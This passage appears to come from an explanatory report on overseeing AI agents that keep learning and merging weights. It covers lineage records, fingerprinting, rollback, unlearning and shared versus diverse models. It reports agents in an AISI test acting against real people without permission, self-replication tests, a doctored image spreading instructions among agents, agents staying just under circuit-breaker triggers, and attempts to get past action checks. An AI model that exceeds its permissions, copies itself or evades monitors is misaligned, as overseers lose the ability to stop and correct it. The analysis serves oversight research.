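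This search fails if no single copy is responsible. If a faulty reward pushed all 1,000 copies slightly towards the same bad habit, leaving out any half of them would change little, and the operator would have to examine the reward instead. Some faults may also appear only when two updates combine, so removing either one hides the fault.

Keeping every update takes a lot of storage. At one byte per weight, 1,000 copies of a trillion-weight model that merge every night produce 365 petabytes of updates a year. Compression like Covenant-72B's would reduce this to about 10 petabytes, but the operator would have to merge the compressed updates for its records to match what went into the model.

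Logs are much smaller than stored updates. If each copy reads and writes 10 million tokens a day, at four bytes per token, 1,000 copies produce about 15 terabytes a year. The operator could keep only the logs and recompute an update when it needs one, but it would have to pay for the training again, and rounding differences could slightly change the result. Keeping logs for years may also break promises to customers about deleting their data.

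### What a model reveals about its ancestry

Without such records, researchers can still work out which earlier models a model comes from by fingerprinting, which means looking for similarities that independently trained models are unlikely to have. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared a merged model with the three models it was made from. Most of the fingerprinting methods it tested still detected substantial similarity to all three.

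Many earlier methods look for a single parent, but a merged model has more than one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) instead tests whether each candidate is more similar to the model than chance would explain. It returns a set that should contain every true relative, with at least a chosen level of confidence. *Stemma* (2026) needs only the models' outputs. It sorts them into a limited number of decisions and checks whether two models make the same decisions in the same regions, which is harder to disguise than similar wording.

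Training data leaves traces too, because every example influences the final model, though later examples weaken the effect of earlier ones. One test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses these traces to check where a text came from. A developer retrains copies of its model on the same data in a different order. If a suspicious text is more probable under the original model than under these copies, it probably came from the original or a descendant.

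These methods can help overseers find other models that may have inherited a known fault, but they can't show which of a company's own copies introduced it, because all of those copies are closely related to the merged model. To identify that copy, the company needs records from before the merge. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) recommends tracking the lineage of AI systems and points to an earlier proposal for "reward reports", which document systems that keep learning after release.

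### Stopping copies that are still learning

Stopping works well when each run is separate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to stop such runs in July 2026, after its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test of hacking skills. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and traced it to 10 of 122 runs. In those ten, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet without permission.

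If those agents had been learning from their work, ending the ten runs would not have been enough, because their logs might have been queued for the next round of training or might already have changed every agent's weights. An operator can reduce this risk by holding logs back before training on them. For example, if 90 per cent of serious incidents are discovered within a week, a seven-day delay gives the operator time to remove the logs of those incidents. But it also delays every useful lesson by a week.

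Agents also give each other work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that any method for stopping an agent must reliably track every process the agent has started or delegated. Otherwise the task may continue elsewhere after the first agent has stopped. The paper also calls for a safe way to resume work, in case the stop was a mistake.

None of these measures work on copies the operator doesn't control. Once someone publishes or steals a set of weights, anyone with the file can copy it, and no one can recall it. The developer can withhold later updates, but whoever has the file can keep training the model.

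Models might also make such copies themselves. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described simplified tests of the skills they would need. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models available by summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did better on the early stages than the later ones, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

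*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that in more recent, simplified tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process. Zhou and Freeman expect much smaller models to match this by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. Copies that spread this way would be hard to shut down because they would have no central point of control. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps.

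*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives a more sceptical assessment. It describes the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative, because one study supports it and another is evidence against it. But both studies date from 2025, so the review doesn't cover Anthropic's results. None of this work shows a model sustaining copies of itself in the real world without human help.

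### Why subtracting a bad update may not work

An operator who finds a bad update right after a plain average can undo it by subtracting its share of the average. Suppose a weight is 4 in the ancestor model, and four copies change it by +1, +1, +2 and −12, where the last change is the bad one. The average change is −2, so the merged weight is 2. The bad copy contributed a quarter of −12, or −3. Subtracting that raises the weight to 5, the same value that the other three copies' quarter shares would have produced without it.

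Now suppose nobody notices at first. The merged model then learns a task that requires an output of 10, and this training changes only w. Because v is 2, w has to rise to 5.

| | v | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged model after learning the task | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| The same model after subtracting the bad quarter | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Clean model after learning the task | 5 | 2 | 10 |

Subtraction restores v but breaks the task, because w had adapted to the wrong value of v. In a real network, billions of weights adapt to each other this way, so subtracting an update should become less reliable the longer training continues. The operator could retrain the model on the task after subtracting, but it would first have to find out which abilities the subtraction had damaged.

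With some merging methods, subtracting a bad copy's contribution fails even right after the merge. In the earlier TIES example, changes of +0.06, +0.03 and −0.05 gave a merged change of +0.045, the average of the two positive ones. If the first copy is bad, subtracting its contribution of +0.03 leaves +0.015. But merging only the other two copies would have given −0.05, because the negative change is larger than the remaining positive one. The operator has to redo the merge without the bad copy, which again requires the separate updates.

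### Going back to an earlier version

Restoring a saved version avoids these problems, but the operator first has to find out when the fault appeared. If it releases a version every five hours and saves each one, it has 1,752 versions to search after a year. It can find the first faulty one in about 11 tests by repeatedly testing the middle version and halving the search range. This assumes that the fault appeared suddenly, stayed, and shows up reliably in the test.

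Restoring an earlier version loses everything the model has learned since. If the operator finds the fault after 30 days, it has to discard up to 144 versions. It could retrain the restored model on the logs from those days, leaving out the ones that caused the fault. However, the faulty model wrote many of the later logs, so the restored model might pick up the fault again from them through subliminal learning. Retraining only on data from outside the model, such as customers' corrections and test results, might be safer, but it would recover less of the learning.

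Restoring the weights also doesn't undo what the model has already done. The model may have written notes that its successors will read, and nobody can take back an email it has sent. Hammond and colleagues suggest that the systems agents work with should include ways to undo the agents' actions, which is easier for a database entry than for an email.

### What unlearning can and can't do

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data without retraining the whole model. Exact unlearning produces a model that the remaining data could have produced. It is easiest when copies have been merged only once, because the operator can leave out the copy trained on that data and average the rest. Once new copies are made from the merged model, the bad data has influenced all of them, and exact unlearning requires redoing the later training and merging.

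Approximate unlearning takes less computation. The developer adjusts the weights until the model behaves as though it had never seen the data. This may be enough to stop a model repeating a customer's address, but the developer can't easily confirm that a disposition has gone. An unlearned fault could return after the next update, as unsafe behaviour did in Bakman and colleagues' fragile models. Ordinary further training isn't a reliable way to remove a fault either, if the influence of old examples fades without disappearing.

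Unlearning also requires the operator to know what to remove. The operator can make a model unlearn a set of fraudulent invoices, but if a habit came from a slightly wrong reward in millions of sessions, there is no small set of examples to remove. The operator can instead correct the reward and train the model towards better behaviour.

### Overseeing a whole population

Hammond and colleagues argue that testing agents one at a time misses faults that grow as agents interact. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and then answer questions about them. Accuracy fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite removed only about 6 per cent of the remaining accuracy on average, a loss an overseer might have accepted in a single test.

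Faults can also spread without any change in the weights. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, the image would reach a million in 20 steps, too few for people to stop the agents one by one.

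They recommend giving agents identifiers, watching for agents that fail in the same way, using a variety of underlying models and introducing updates gradually. They also warn that if neither the developer nor the user could reasonably have expected what an agent did, the law may hold neither liable for the harm.

Tomašev and colleagues consider a future in which general intelligence emerges from many specialised agents working together. They propose that the agents trade in a controlled market that limits their access to the outside world. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have a cryptographic identity linked to a legal owner. A tamper-resistant log would record decisions and transactions, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity that grew too quickly. Some of the triggers would be secret, because agents could otherwise keep their activity just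 below them.

This scheme logs who sent what to whom when agents trade, but merging the agents' weights can pass a habit from one agent to all the others without any transaction. Their identities and owners stay the same, so the records might contain nothing unusual. To close this gap, the market's operator would also have to record every merge and update.

### Tying authority to an agent that changes

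*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap for robots that keep learning. A name or version number soon stops describing such a robot, and a fingerprint of its weights is out of date after one update. The paper therefore ties the robot's identity to a contract that sets out its purpose, authority, permitted skills and who may update it. A short code calculated from the contract changes if anyone alters the text.

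The robot can learn as long as its actions stay within the contract. It needs a signed change from its operator, entered in a public record, to gain new authority, move to a different body or switch to another supplier's model. Skills and data from other robots also arrive through signed transfers, and the receiving robot admits them only if its contract allows them. Deleting a memory requires a signed record too, because an unrecorded deletion could destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

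A separate program enforces the contract by checking the effect of each action before it happens. Qin and colleagues tested such checks against 32 attempts to get round them. A check based on an action's name wrongly allowed 75 per cent of the attempts, while one that traced what the action touched allowed none. They also tried to recognize a model from its answers to 24 questions, but two models from different companies gave identical answers, so the test could not have revealed that someone had replaced one with the other.

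The guarantee holds only if the program judges effects correctly. Qin and colleagues say a program can do this for a limited set of well-defined actions, but not in general for an agent that can run any program. They disclose that they built their example system themselves, and they say nobody has yet shown the whole scheme working over a robot's full life.

Limiting an agent's authority is most useful when the harm requires an action the agent isn't allowed to take. If a merge made an invoice agent try to empty the company's account, it would do little damage if the agent couldn't make payments. Limits on authority would help less if a merge made a medical AI give worse advice, because giving advice is what it is authorized to do.

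Signatures can also become a formality. If 1,000 copies each request one extension a week, the operator receives 200 requests per working day, or one every 2.4 minutes over eight hours. Qin and colleagues suggest lighter approval for routine extensions, but someone would still have to decide which extensions are routine.

### Is one shared model easier to oversee?

There is a good case for pooling everything into one model, because overseers then have one current version to test and one correction reaches every copy. AISI's jailbreak tests suggest that central corrections can matter. Between two leading systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get round the protections against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. But AISI also notes that developers can't patch weaknesses in published weights, because they no longer host the model. A single correction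 therefore reaches only the copies an operator still controls.

A simple calculation shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose again that any model has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that each copy of a flawed model has a 1 per cent chance per day of revealing the flaw, and that overseers fix the model as soon as one copy does.

| | One model shared by 1,000 copies | 1,000 independent models |
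|---|---|---|
| Expected number of flawed copies | 10 | 10 |
| Typical time before a fix | 1 day | 100 days |
| Expected harm, in days of flawed operation | 10 | 1,000 |
| Copies that could fail together | 1,000 | about 10 |

The shared model has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw in all 1,000 copies, so the expected number of flawed copies is the same. But if all 1,000 copies show the same flaw, someone will almost certainly notice on the first day, and one fix will repair them all. The shared model's expected harm is therefore a hundredth as large.

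This advantage disappears if the flaw stays hidden until a certain date and then causes permanent damage. Nobody can fix it in time, whether or not the model is shared, but with a shared model no sound copies are left to limit the damage. That is why Hammond and colleagues want more variety among models.

A single shared model is easier to oversee when faults appear early, the damage is reversible and the operator can update every copy. Using a variety of models is safer when faults are hidden or the first failure could be catastrophic. It also protects people if the shared model's operator has bad intentions, since the operator can spread harmful changes through central updates as easily as repairs.

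Separate copies of one ancestor may offer little of this protection. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that copies can inherit the same flaw or drift in the same direction. Each copy would still need its own repair and test. Real variety probably requires models with different ancestors and different training.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest another reason to prefer many agents. Overseers may find it easier to regulate visible transactions between agents than to understand the thoughts of a single powerful AI. This is plausible if the agents communicate in readable text, but if they share what they learn by merging weights, much of the exchange becomes as hard to interpret as the inside of one model.

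An operator can combine the two approaches by merging the working copies but keeping their monitor separate. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one advanced AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning. If the monitor is a copy of the agent it reviews, or takes part in the same merges, it may acquire the same faults. A monitor with a different ancestor is less likely to acquire them. However, AISI found that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.
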